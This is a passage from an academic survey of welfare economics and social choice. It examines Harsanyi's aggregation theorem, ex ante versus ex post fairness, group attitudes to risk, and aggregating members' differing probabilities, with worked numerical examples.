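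This looks unfair, because in each case the two members start at the same level and would gain the same amount. The group breaks the principle of impartiality that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk rely on. Risk-prioritarians answer that everyone could have agreed to the arrangement in advance. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and the alternative is to toss a coin for the gain in whichever case arises. Both members then prefer the arrangement. It guarantees the cautious member a welfare of 25, with a utility of 5, compared with an expected utility of 4.5 from the coin tosses. It gives the risk-neutral member an expected welfare of 32, compared with 28.5.

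The reply is less persuasive if only the first case ever arises, because the risk-neutral member is then left at 0 for being willing to take gambles that nobody offered. This reading also requires adding to the theorem a measure of welfare, a way of scaling the curves against each other, and the moral claim that attitudes to risk matter even when there is no risk. The result is not utilitarian, since the group may choose an option with less total welfare.

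### Attitudes to risk when nothing is risky

Whatever vNM utilities measure, if a group adds them up, its members' attitudes to risk will affect its choices between certain outcomes. Suppose two people can have incomes of (100, 0) or (36, 36), and the group gives them equal weight. If both are risk-neutral about income, with utility equal to income, the totals are 100 and 72, and the group prefers the unequal outcome. If both become risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of income, the totals are 10 and 12, and the group prefers the equal outcome. The group's preference changes even though neither outcome involves risk and each person still prefers more income to less.

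Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, shows how difficult this makes it to say that a group has its own attitude to risk. It seems natural to require that a group become more risk-averse when all its members do. Hayashi uses the standard definition, under which one set of preferences is more risk-averse than another if both rank guaranteed outcomes in the same way and, whenever the more risk-averse one favours a lottery over a guaranteed outcome, so does the other.

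Combined with ex ante Pareto and the vNM axioms, this requirement leads to what Hayashi calls conditional dictatorship. For each combination of the members' rankings of riskless outcomes, the group always copies one particular member's preferences among lotteries. Which member it copies can change if those rankings change, but not if only the members' attitudes to risk change. When income is the only good and everyone wants more of it, only one combination of rankings is possible, so the same member always decides.

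The proof starts from the definition, which requires the more risk-averse group to rank riskless outcomes as the less risk-averse one did. Changes in the members' attitudes to risk alone therefore cannot alter that ranking. But by Harsanyi's theorem, the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If two risk-neutral members both have positive weights, the group always trades income between them at the same rate. If their utilities become square roots of income, the rate depends on how much each of them already has, whatever the new weights are. The group's ranking of riskless outcomes must therefore change, unless only one member has any weight.

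Loosening the definition, so that a group could count as more risk-averse even if its ranking of certain outcomes changed, would not remove the problem, which also appears in choices that involve risk. Compare the certain outcome (100, 0) with a lottery that gives both people 49 or both people 25, with equal chances. The risk-neutral group values the lottery at 74 and the certain outcome at 100, so it declines the lottery. The risk-averse group values them at 12 and 10, so it accepts. The more cautious group takes the risk because adding up its members' utilities also makes it care more about equality.

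Hayashi sees two ways to avoid the dictator. We can accept that people's attitudes to risk should affect how a group ranks certain outcomes, as James Mirrlees did in work on optimal taxation. Or we can stop treating attitudes to risk as a matter of taste for which each person is responsible. A unanimous preference between lotteries would then carry less weight, and we might drop ex ante Pareto. Hayashi also attributes part of the difficulty to the assumption that the group maximises expected utility, which ties its aversion to risk to its aversion to inequality.

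### The same conflict for one person

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, find a similar conflict before anyone adds up different people's utilities. They ask how well off a person is, given what that person faces and how that person feels about risk. They want the answer to satisfy three principles:

- If one person is at least as well off as another however things turn out, that person is at least as well off beforehand. They call this statewise dominance.
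- When we compare two prospects for the same person, we follow that person's own preferences.
- When there is no risk, attitudes to risk make no difference to how well off someone is.

No ranking satisfies all three. To see why, suppose a cautious person's utility is the square root of income and a risk-neutral person's utility is income itself. Each could receive either 22,500 for certain or an even chance of 10,000 or 40,000. The cautious person is indifferent, because the certain income gives a utility of 150 and the gamble gives 100 or 200, which also averages 150. The risk-neutral person prefers the gamble, because it pays 25,000 on average.

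By the last principle, the two people are equally well off when both have 10,000 and when both have 40,000. By statewise dominance, they are therefore equally well off when both face the gamble. They are also equally well off with a certain 22,500. But the cautious person is as well off with the gamble as with the certain income, so the risk-neutral person must be too. That contradicts the risk-neutral person's preference for the gamble.

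We could give up statewise dominance and judge each prospect by its certainty equivalent, the certain income that the person finds equally good. Two examples in Fleurbaey and Zuber's 2020 working paper together show the problem with this. Suppose cautious people face an even chance of an income of 10,000 or 40,000, and an education programme would make them risk-neutral but reduce these incomes to 9,000 and 37,000. The certainty equivalent rises from 22,500 to 23,000, so the programme looks worthwhile. But it leaves people poorer whatever happens, and we would want to cancel it once we knew which incomes they would receive. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this option the least attractive because it means planning something we already know we will regret.

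We could instead respect people's preferences only among outcomes that involve no risk, and use the same utility function for everyone who ranks those outcomes the same way. But we might then judge that a frightened person is doing well with a gamble they would pay a great deal to avoid.

The remaining option is to let people's attitudes to risk affect how well off they are even when they face no risk. The cautious person with 22,500 might then be worse off than the risk-neutral person with the same income. This fits the scaling that Fleurbaey and Zuber propose elsewhere, which treats risk aversion as a burden.

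The conflict also arises for groups, even if we apply the Pareto condition only to prospects that leave all members as well off as each other in each state. If the members are all cautious in the same way, the group must follow their shared preference, and it must follow their new one if they all become risk-neutral. But if the members' attitudes to risk don't affect how the group ranks outcomes that are certain, statewise dominance again prevents those attitudes from affecting how it ranks lotteries.

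Fleurbaey and Zuber think two of these ways out are reasonable: counting risk aversion as a burden, or replacing people's own attitudes to risk with ones that society considers acceptable. The second requires a theory of which attitudes are acceptable, and they know of none.

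## Can a group be fair and still maximise expected utility?

Two fairness objections to Harsanyi's theorem conflict with different premises, as the four-outcome example shows. Suppose the group gives its two members equal weight, so that B, where only the first member gains, and C, where only the second gains, are equally good.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying Independence to a society's choices. Suppose only one of two members can have an indivisible good. Flipping a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to the first member, because the flip gives the second member a "fair shake". But if the group is indifferent about which member gets the good, Independence forbids it from preferring the coin flip to giving the good to the first member for certain. Mongin and Pivato note that Robert Strotz had already used much the same example.

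The other objection concerns two coin flips, one over A and D and the other over B and C. Both members are indifferent between the flips, but only the flip over A and D always leaves the members equal. A group that cares about equality might therefore prefer that flip, but Pareto indifference forbids this.

The objections lead to two kinds of egalitarianism. Ex ante egalitarians want members to have equal prospects. They prefer the flip between B and C to B for certain, but are indifferent between the two flips. Ex post egalitarians want members to end up equal. They prefer the flip between A and D to the flip between B and C, which they think is no better than B for certain, since one member ends up without a gain either way.

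Only ex ante egalitarianism conflicts with the vNM axioms. An ex post egalitarian group can still maximise expected utility. For example, if it assigns a utility of 1 to A, 0.25 to B and C, and 0 to D, it maximises expected utility by preferring a coin flip between A and D to one between B and C. However, such a group sometimes prefers one option when all its members are indifferent.

### One person's principle, many people

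In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarianism takes a principle of choice that suits one person and applies it to a whole society. A person can reasonably accept a loss now for a greater gain later, because the same person bears the loss and enjoys the gain. When a society imposes a loss on some people so that others gain more, the losers may get nothing in return. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

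The coin flips show where the principle stops applying. Suppose A, B, C and D instead describe one person's weekend, with sunshine on both days, only on Saturday, only on Sunday, or on neither. If sunshine is equally good on either day, this person has no reason to want a coin to decide which day is sunny, because nobody else is missing out. But in the group, the coin gives a chance to someone who would otherwise have none.

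A sunny Saturday can also make up for a wet Sunday, because the same person experiences both. That person might therefore be indifferent between exactly one sunny day and an even chance of two or none. In the group, the first member's gain doesn't compensate the second member for their loss.

Harsanyi's theorem derives the adding up of utilities from its premises, so anyone who accepts Rawls's charge must reject a premise. Diamond's case gives a reason to reject Independence for groups. The comparison of the two flips gives a reason to reject Pareto indifference, which is more surprising, because Harsanyi adopted that condition to make social judgements depend on individuals alone. But Pareto indifference counts only each member's own prospects, so it leaves out inequality, which depends on how members fare compared with one another.

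### Has nature already flipped the coin?

Harsanyi answered Diamond in 1975, arguing in part that social decisions must meet the same standards of rationality as individual ones. Amartya Sen objected that this begs the question, since the dispute is about what those standards are.

Harsanyi's other reply was that our genes and life histories are already the result of what he called "the great biological lottery produced by nature", and he asked why a lottery run by officials should be any fairer. Suppose a country must send one of two men to war, and they differ only in that one has green eyes and the other blue. A rule of drafting the green-eyed man also leaves the choice to chance, because before the two were born nobody knew which of them would have green eyes.

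Epstein and Segal discuss this example and reply that a lottery is better only if society is indifferent about which man to draft. If an established rule already uses eye colour as the lottery, the green-eyed man has had his chance and society should not hold another. They also use this argument against utilitarianism, with an example in which organ transplants are free and perfectly safe. When someone's kidney failed, the state could pick a citizen at random and force the two to swap kidneys. A utilitarian who counts both people equally would be indifferent between forcing the swap and doing nothing. Epstein and Segal's society would refuse to force it, because it treats the natural chance of kidney failure as a lottery that has already been held.

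This makes Diamond's view coherent, but it doesn't settle many real cases, because someone still has to decide which accidents count as fair draws. Their theory doesn't specify the point in time from which chances count. Eye colour seems a fair way to choose a soldier only if officials adopted the rule before they knew whom it would send to war.

Harsanyi could also accept some reasons for lotteries. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. At his trial, Judge Baldwin said that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because this guards against "partiality and oppression". A group that satisfies Independence can use lots for that purpose, because a corrupt decision does further harm. Diamond's objection applies even if the decision-maker is honest.

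### A group that prefers to flip

Epstein and Segal replace the group's Independence with two conditions. One is a preference for mixing. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries, and one member prefers the first while another prefers the second, the group must prefer a fair coin flip between them to either lottery.

They call the other condition mixture symmetry. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries, it must also be indifferent between a 70:30 mixture of them and a 30:70 mixture, and likewise for any other proportions. They argue that indifference between the lotteries means the members' competing claims balance, so favouring one of the mixtures would show a bias.

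If the members satisfy the vNM axioms and the group also satisfies Continuity and Strong Pareto, its ranking must have a quadratic form. That is, the group adds up multiples of the members' expected utilities, their squares and their products. One example that treats two members alike is

W = u₁² + u₂² + 4u₁u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the members' expected utilities, on scales that make them non-negative. This ranks lotteries by the square of the members' average expected utility minus a third of the variance between them, so it rewards high prospects and penalises unequal ones.

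B and C each score 1. A fair flip between them gives each member an expected utility of 0.5 and scores 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5, so the group prefers the flip. Giving either B or C a 75% chance scores 1.375. But a fair flip between A and D also scores 1.5. Because the formula contains only expected utilities, the rule answers Diamond's objection but does not address the ex post one.

Mongin and Pivato add that Sen's doubts about whether vNM utility measures welfare apply here as much as to Harsanyi's sum. If the utilities don't measure welfare, equalising them may not make people's prospects equally good.

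### Should the group flip again?

Suppose the coin lands on B. If the group applies the same formula to its remaining options, B scores 1 and another flip between B and C scores 1.5. So it flips again, and by the same reasoning it never gives the good to anyone.

The economist Mark Machina answered this charge in 1989 with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather flip a coin than simply choose. If the losing child cites this preference and asks for another flip, she can reply that the child has already had a chance. She wanted the children to have equal chances, and a second flip would make them unequal.

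Epstein and Segal's formula supports her. If the group keeps B after the coin selects it, each member had a 50% chance overall, and the plan scores 1.5. If the group flips once more when the first member wins, the first member's chance falls to 25% and the second's rises to 75%, so the plan scores 1.375. If it switches to C instead, the second member gets the good however the coin lands, and the plan scores 1. A group that judges its remaining options as parts of the whole plan therefore keeps to the coin's first result.

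Peter Hammond's consequentialism rules out this answer, because it requires the group to rank its remaining options without regard to what might have happened. Epstein and Segal think respect for the process matters more, and add that a decision-maker who kept flipping would lose all credibility. I find their answer convincing as a defence against endless flipping, but it requires the group to keep track of chances that have already passed, as the earlier example of health and money showed.

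Others have tried to keep both Diamond's intuition and Independence. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, argues that if giving people a fair chance matters, losing after a fair toss is a different outcome from losing by decree. The philosopher John Broome defended building such considerations into people's utilities. The group might then give B a utility of 1 if someone decrees it and 1.2 if it follows a fair toss, and do the same for C. The flip then has an expected utility of 1.2, compared with 1 for decreeing either outcome, so the group can prefer the flip and still maximise expected utility.

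This works, but if the process can always count as part of the outcome, Independence excludes very little. The theorem also requires the group to rank every lottery over its outcomes, including one that gives "B after a fair toss" for certain, and it is hard to say what such a lottery would be.

### Fair prospects, unequal results

A group that looks only at its members' prospects can choose something it knows it will regret. Mongin and Pivato borrow an example from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico. Under one plan, two members have utilities of 3 and 1 for certain. Under the other, a coin toss decides whether they get (4, 0) or (0, 4). The gamble gives each member an expected utility of 2, so ex ante egalitarians favour it. But whichever way the coin lands, the result is more unequal than (3, 1), and the total is no higher.

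Epstein and Segal's formula scores this gamble at 24 and the certain plan at 22, so the group should choose the gamble. Yet (4, 0) and (0, 4) would each score only 16 if they were certain. Choosing the gamble violates statewise dominance, because the group ranks the certain plan above either result of the gamble.

Fleurbaey describes a similar problem with climate change. Suppose the change will either benefit people near the poles and harm people near the equator, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution is much worse than it would be without the change. If each person's expected utility stays the same, ex ante egalitarians must call the change harmless, even though they will call it a catastrophe once they know who has lost.

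### Judging how people end up

Adding up the square roots of the members' utilities, the obvious way to favour equal results, doesn't answer the ex post objection. It makes a given gain count for more when it goes to someone worse off, but the square roots of 0 and 1 are still 0 and 1. A therefore still scores 2, B and C score 1, and D scores 0, so the group is indifferent between the two flips. Any other function of each member's utility has the same problem, because the expected value of a sum depends only on each member's own chances.

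Adding square roots of utilities can also lead the group to reject an option that every member prefers, even when no option creates inequality between them. Suppose a gamble gives both members a utility of 100 or both 0, with equal chances, and the alternative gives each a certain 36. Both prefer the gamble because its expected utility is 50 for each of them. But the sum of square roots averages 10 for the gamble and is 12 for the certain outcome, so the group refuses the gamble.

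Fleurbaey avoids both problems by converting each final outcome into its equally-distributed equivalent, the level of utility that would be exactly as good if everyone had it. One formula for two members is

e = ((√u₁ + √u₂)/2)².

The group then maximises the expected value of e. When both members have the same utility, e equals that utility, so the group now accepts the gamble over 100 and 0.

In the four-outcome example, e is 1 for A, 0.25 for B and C, and 0 for D. The coin flip between A and D is worth 0.5 and the one between B and C is worth 0.25, so the group prefers the first, which always leaves its members equal. In doing so, it maximises expected utility, with e as its utility function. But B for certain is also worth 0.25, so the group is indifferent between B and the flip between B and C, and places no value on giving the second member a chance.

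Fleurbaey assumes that the group has a complete and transitive ranking and satisfies statewise dominance, but not that it satisfies the vNM axioms. He also assumes that the group follows a unanimous preference both when no option involves risk and when all members will be equally well off whatever happens. These conditions imply that the group ranks prospects by the expected value of some equally-distributed equivalent.

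We can compare both flips with an outcome in which each member has a utility of 0.5 for certain. The flip over A and D exposes both members to the same risk, and both find it as good as the certain 0.5, so the group does too. A group that dislikes inequality ranks the certain 0.5 above both B and C, so by statewise dominance it must also rank it above a flip between them. It must therefore prefer the flip over A and D to the flip over B and C. Anyone who accepts these conditions and dislikes inequality between certain outcomes has to reject Pareto indifference.

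### When everyone wants the gamble

Fleurbaey's group may also override a strict preference that all its members share. In another of Mongin and Pivato's examples, the group chooses between two coin tosses. The first gives its two members either (9, 81) or (81, 9), and the second gives them either (25, 64) or (64, 25). Each member expects 45 from the first toss and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. But e is 36 for either result of the first toss and 42.25 for either result of the second, so the group chooses the second.

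Fleurbaey's defence is that the members agree only because they don't know how the coin will land. If they knew, the one facing 9 would want the second gamble and the one facing 81 would want the first. The group already knows that the first gamble will leave one member with 9 and the other with 81, but not which member will get which. Fleurbaey argues that informed preferences matter more than uninformed ones, so the group should give priority to what the worse-off member would want after learning the result.

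This defence is much weaker when only one member takes a risk. Suppose both have a utility of 4, and the first can swap theirs for an even chance of 9 or 0. The gamble raises this member's expected utility to 4.5 and does not affect the other. But e would be 6.25 or 1, which averages 3.625, below the current 4, so the group forbids the gamble. The group does not know how unequal the members will end up, and Fleurbaey admits that the argument from information seems to fail here.

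The unaffected member might even be dead. The dead face no more risk, but if the group includes them, their past utilities can determine whether the living may take a gamble. If the group leaves out the dead, it accepts the gamble in the example, because e then equals the first member's utility. But its judgements may then change as people die, which Fleurbaey regards as a serious failure of rationality.

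A small change to the rule can't solve this either. Suppose the group must follow the shared preference of any subgroup whose members all face the same risk while everyone else faces none. Fleurbaey proves that this requirement and statewise dominance together still imply a weighted sum of utilities.

Some ex post rules override members less often. One scores each outcome by half the average utility plus half the lowest utility. It also scores A at 1, B and C at 0.25, and D at 0. The rule belongs to the generalised Gini family, in which a member's weight depends on their rank from worst off to best off. Fleurbaey shows that rules in this family respect unanimous preferences between prospects if neither prospect can change who is better off than whom.

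### Equal chances and equal results

Saito (2013) combines the two kinds of equality in *Social Preferences under Risk*. His example is a man who finds one Super Bowl ticket and wonders whether to flip a coin for it with his brother. The flip would give them equal chances, but the man knows he would envy his brother if he lost.

Saito designed the rule for a person who is partly selfish, but shows that it works with other ways of scoring outcomes. For our group, let G be half the average utility plus half the lowest. The group's score for a lottery is

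δ × G(expected utilities) + (1 − δ) × (expected value of G),

where δ, a number from 0 to 1, is the importance of equal chances relative to equal results. With δ = 0.5, B scores 0.25. The flip over B and C has a G of 0.5 for its expected utilities and an expected G of 0.25, so it scores 0.375. The flip over A and D scores 0.5 on both parts. The group therefore ranks the flip over A and D first, the flip over B and C next, and B for certain last, which satisfies both objections.

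The group violates Independence whenever δ is above 0 and Pareto indifference whenever δ is below 1, so it violates both when δ is strictly between 0 and 1. If δ is above 0.5, the group also prefers the coin flip between (4, 0) and (0, 4) to a certain (3, 1). Fleurbaey rejects such combinations because they have the faults of both approaches.

Saito cites experiments suggesting that some people value equal chances. In one, Philipp Kircher, Sandra Ludwig and Alvaro Sandroni let 60 people choose between receiving one euro, giving it to the Red Cross, and an even chance of either. A quarter chose the even chance. But someone who was indifferent between keeping the euro and donating it might have made the same choice without valuing the chance itself.

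### Risks that strike everyone together

A group may also have the opposite preference between the two flips. If D is a disaster, the flip over A and D carries a 50% risk that everyone suffers it together, whereas the flip over B and C always spares someone. For example, a government might reasonably treat a pandemic differently from unrelated accidents that kill the same number of people.

Al-Najjar and Pomatto (2018), in *Aggregate Risk and the Pareto Principle*, allow for this by restricting the Pareto condition to lotteries in which each member's result is independent of everyone else's. They keep the vNM axioms for the group and require it, roughly, to treat groups of equal size alike. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1 and a very large population, the group then maximises the expected value of

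φ(average utility),

where φ is some increasing function.

Suppose everyone has a 50% chance of gaining. If the risks are independent, almost exactly half the population will gain, and the policy's value is φ(0.5). If everyone gains or loses together, its value is the average of φ(1) and φ(0). When φ is the square root, the values are about 0.71 for independent risks and 0.5 for a shared fate, so the group prefers independent risks. When φ is the square, they are 0.25 and 0.5, so the group prefers a shared fate. In a group of two, the coin flip between B and C also has a value of φ(0.5) under this formula, because exactly half the group gains.

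The theorem depends on the population being large, because independent risks then almost cancel out. In small groups, the restricted condition allows other rules, including ones that multiply members' utilities. For example, the group that cares only about complete success satisfies the condition. If the two members' results are independent, the chance that both succeed is the product of their individual chances, so the group never objects to a change that both members like.

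The formula gives the group an attitude to shared risk but no concern for inequality between people when outcomes are certain. It ranks certain outcomes by average utility, so (1, 0) ranks equal to (0.5, 0.5) whatever φ is. Fleurbaey also doubts that avoiding shared disasters should matter in itself. He suggests that the idea appeals to us because a catastrophe could prevent later generations from existing, and that the group should account for this by counting those generations as members.

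The table compares the rules on the two objections. The scores are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | B for certain | Even chance of B or C | Even chance of A or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Epstein and Segal, quadratic example | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fleurbaey, with square roots | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Saito, with δ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Al-Najjar and Pomatto, with φ a square root | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

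If B and C are equally good, any group that satisfies Independence must be indifferent between the options in the first two columns. Any group that satisfies Pareto indifference must be indifferent between those in the last two. A group that wants to answer both objections must therefore give up both premises.

### Fairness without agreed probabilities

All these rules assume that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Collective decisions under uncertainty* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) extends ex ante fairness to groups whose members may disagree about the probabilities. Its rule scales each member's utility from 0 to 1 over the possible outcomes and calculates each member's expected utility from that member's own beliefs. The group has a set of possible weightings of its members and scores each option by the lowest weighted sum of expected utilities that any of these weightings produces.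 This gives more weight to members whose expected utility is low.

Suppose the group allows each member's weight to be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, with the two weights adding up to 1. B's lowest score is 0.25, when the first member has the least weight, and C's lowest score is also 0.25. A coin flip between B and C scores 0.5 whatever the weights, and so does a flip between A and D. The rule therefore ranks Diamond's coin flip above B and C, but the score doesn't depend on whether the members end up equal.

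Kurata and Nakamura don't assume that the group maximises expected utility, and their condition on mixing is milder than Epstein and Segal's. It applies only to coin flips that every member considers fair, and requires only that such a flip be at least as good as one of its two outcomes. Extending the condition to every way of hedging between two outcomes forces the group to care only about its worst-off member. Strengthening their weakened version of Independence instead leads to relative utilitarianism, with a single fixed set of weights.

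The rule also specifies how to compare members' utilities, which Epstein and Segal leave open. But it has the usual fault of ex ante fairness, which is that a gamble can score higher than a certain outcome even when every result of the gamble scores lower. With the weights above and utilities scaled from 0 to 1, a certain (3, 1) scores 0.375. A coin flip between (4, 0) and (0, 4) scores 0.5, although each result scores only 0.25 on its own. Because the rule satisfies the Pareto principle even when beliefs differ, a group following it would approve the duel between two overconfident men.

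## Does the result survive different beliefs or departures from expected utility?

Harsanyi's theorem does not cover groups whose members disagree about probabilities, like the two overconfident duellists. The standard theory of choice without given probabilities comes from the statistician Leonard Savage (1954). Savage considered acts, which are options whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. Planting wheat is an act, because its outcome depends on whether the summer is wet or dry. A person whose preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms chooses as if they had given each state a probability and each outcome a utility, and maximised expected utility.

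If a group of such people chose in the same way, using an average of their probabilities and a weighted sum of their utilities, it would sometimes go against a preference that all its members share.

### A bet that everyone wants

Suppose two members can make a bet. In one state of the world, the first member gets a utility of 1 and the second gets −1. In the other state, the payoffs are reversed. Without the bet, both get 0. Each member assigns a probability of 0.8 to the state in which they win, so each expects a utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and wants to bet. Strong Pareto therefore requires the group to prefer the bet, because both members do. But their utilities add up to zero in both states, so a group that gives them equal weight is indifferent, whatever probabilities it uses.

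The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. The members disagree about which state is likely and about which would be good, and the two disagreements cancel out.

Unequal weights don't solve the problem if the stakes can vary. If the first member's weight is twice the second's, a bet can give them 1 and −2 in one state, and −1 and 2 in the other. The weighted total is again zero in both states, but the first member expects 0.6 and the second expects 1.2. We can construct such a bet for any two positive weights.

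Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved an impossibility result of this kind in 1979, using conditions like Arrow's. In 1995, Mongin proved one closer to Harsanyi's theorem. Mongin and Pivato state Mongin's result for two members who rank at least one pair of acts the same way. If the members and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, the group satisfies Strong Pareto, and the members' utility functions differ by more than the choice of zero and unit, then the members must assign the same probability to every event.

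Mongin's proof first shows, as in Harsanyi's theorem, that the group's expected utility is a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant. The next step is to write out each expected utility state by state. Suppose there are two states, and an act gives outcome x in one and y in the other. Let the first member, the second member and the group give the first state probabilities p, r and q. Then

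qU(x) + (1 − q)U(y) = a[pu₁(x) + (1 − p)u₁(y)] + b[ru₂(x) + (1 − r)u₂(y)] + constant,

where a and b are the members' weights. If we change only x, the group's utility U must change in step with (ap/q)u₁ + (br/q)u₂. If we change only y, it must change in step with [a(1 − p)/(1 − q)]u₁ + [b(1 − r)/(1 − q)]u₂. But U is the same function in both states, so when u₁ and u₂ are independent, each member's weight must be the same in both expressions. For the first member this means that p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is true only if p = q. In the same way, r = q.

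In the betting example, p is 0.8 and r is 0.2, so if a and b are equal, the group would have to count the first member's utility four times as heavily as the second's in one state and a quarter as heavily in the other. It would give each member more weight in the state that member thinks likely.

One could allow this by letting the group's utility for an outcome depend on the state. For example, Mongin and Pivato suggest that a society that cares how income is distributed in normal times might stop caring if climate change had nearly destroyed life on earth. But one could then no longer infer the group's probabilities from its choices, because halving a state's probability and doubling the utilities in that state would leave those choices unchanged. Mongin rejected this approach for that reason.

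Aggregation works if the members differ only in their utilities, which is Harsanyi's case, or only in their probabilities. For example, two doctors may want the same thing for a patient but disagree about the diagnosis. A group that shares their utilities and averages their probabilities will respect every preference they have in common.

Relaxing expected utility for the group does not help much either. Mongin and Pivato report that several authors have proved similar impossibilities with only statewise dominance in place of Savage's central axiom. In the betting example, the group finds each possible result of the bet exactly as good as not betting, so if it respects dominance, it must be indifferent between betting and not betting.

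The conflict is therefore between respecting what members want ex ante and judging the results ex post. Many welfare economists have sided with ex post judgement. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse object that what counts as a final result depends on how finely we describe it. For example, "The first man wins the duel" leaves open whether the police arrest him. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse construct a case in which a group switches back and forth between the same two options as it refines its descriptions.

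### Respecting unanimity only when beliefs agree

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) assign each man in the duel a utility of 1 for winning, −5 for dying and 0 for not duelling. He therefore wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six. If each is 90% sure of winning, each has an expected utility of 0.4 from fighting. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement is no reason for society to approve the duel, not that the duel must be wrong. There can be other reasons to approve a unanimous choice. In Mongin and Pivato's example of spurious unanimity, the two members' utilities are 20 and −10 in one state and −10 and 20 in the other. The total is 10 in both states, so a group that adds utilities has a reason to accept the option even if it ignores the unanimity.

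Gilboa and colleagues apply Pareto indifference only to acts for which all members agree on the probability of every outcome. They prove that a group satisfies this condition if and only if its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. The result requires everyone to satisfy Savage's axioms and to have probabilities that can be divided as finely as one likes.

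The condition constrains the group's beliefs through events that every member thinks are as likely to happen as not. Suppose every member gives rain a probability of one half. Each is then indifferent between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it stays dry. The condition requires the group to be indifferent too, so the group must also give rain a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues show that this constraint is enough to make the group's probabilities a weighted sum of the members'. Events whose probabilities everyone agrees on can then serve as lotteries with known probabilities, so by Harsanyi's theorem the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

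In the duel, averaging the men's beliefs gives each a 50% chance of winning. With equal weights on their utilities, the group values the duel at 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so it opposes the duel. The weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on utilities, so a group can rely heavily on a good forecaster's probabilities without giving that person's wishes extra weight.

Members can also agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. In Mongin and Pivato's three-state example, A learns that the third state is false and B learns that the first is false.

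| Probabilities | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both members at the start | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| A, after learning that state 3 is false | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| B, after learning that state 1 is false | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average of A and B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Both must choose between two acts. The first pays 100 in states 1 and 3, and the second pays 100 in state 2. Each person gives the first act a 96% chance of paying, so the condition applies and the group must prefer it. But their combined information proves that the true state is 2, so the first act will pay nothing.

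### Should a group average its members' probabilities?

Averaging has another drawback when the group learns something. Dietrich (2021) shows this in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* with a variant of the duel in which the second man is reckless and gives dying a utility of 0. The first man would win in state 1, where he is stronger. The second man would win in state 2, where he is stronger, and in state 3, where he has a better weapon. The first man gives the three states probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The averages are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40.

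Everyone then learns that the second man has no better weapon, which rules out state 3. Bayes' rule requires a person to keep the ratio between the probabilities of the remaining states. For the group this ratio was 5 to 1, so the new probabilities should be about 0.83 and 0.17. But if the members update first and the group then averages their new probabilities, it gets 0.72 and 0.28. With average utilities, the group values a win for the first man at 0.5 and a win for the second at −2, so the duel is worth about 0.08 with the first pair of probabilities and −0.19 with the second. The group would therefore plan to fight if state 3 were ruled out, but decide against it once that happened.

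Dietrich's solution is to take the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each state, then rescale the results to add up to one. The first man thinks state 1 is 17 times as likely as state 2, and the second man thinks they are equally likely, so the group's ratio is the geometric mean of 17 and 1, about 4.1. Ruling out state 3 changes neither man's ratio, so it doesn't change the group's. Dietrich proves that, with at least three states, this is the only kind of rule that is continuous, always agrees with Bayes' rule, and satisfies a very weak Pareto condition, which applies only when all members have the same probabilities for everything. The group's utility is still a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

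The geometric mean also gives the right answer in Mongin and Pivato's example. States 1 and 3 each get a probability of zero from one member, so the group gives them zero and concludes that state 2 is true. But the geometric mean can understate the combined evidence. If two people both start at 50% and independent evidence leads each to 80%, the combined evidence supports about 94%, because each piece multiplies the odds by four. The geometric mean is still 80%. If a group can ask its members for their evidence, it should do so before averaging their probabilities.

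### Members who consider several probabilities

People often can't settle on a single probability. Someone might think the chance of a recession is anywhere from 20% to 80%. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, such a person ranks one act at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the range. If neither act meets this condition, the person reserves judgement, like the earlier members with several utility functions.

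Under Bewley's model, members agree unanimously less often, which makes the Pareto principle easier to satisfy. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes a 2016 theorem by Eric Danan and three co-authors for the case where the members' and the group's preferences all fit this model. If each member cares about some difference between outcomes that leaves the others indifferent, the Pareto principle holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with non-negative weights, and the group uses only probabilities that every member with a positive weight considers plausible. For example, if one member's range for an event is 20% to 50% and another's is 40% to 80%, the group may use anything from 40% to 50%. A bet that both members accept must look good to each of them throughout this overlap, so it looks good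 to the group too. If the ranges don't overlap, the group has to give at least one member zero weight.

Nakamura (2026) notes in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* that the same overlap determines whether people who start with no risk could all gain by betting with one another. Nakamura's own result makes the condition stricter for people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. Each probability has a penalty, which is zero for the most plausible ones. A person ranks one act at least as high as another if, for every probability, its expected utility plus the penalty is at least the other act's expected utility. A group that satisfies the Pareto principle must then ignore someone unless all members consider the same probability most plausible. For example, if one member's single best estimate is 50% and another's is 51%, the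 group must ignore someone even if each finds the other's estimate almost as plausible.

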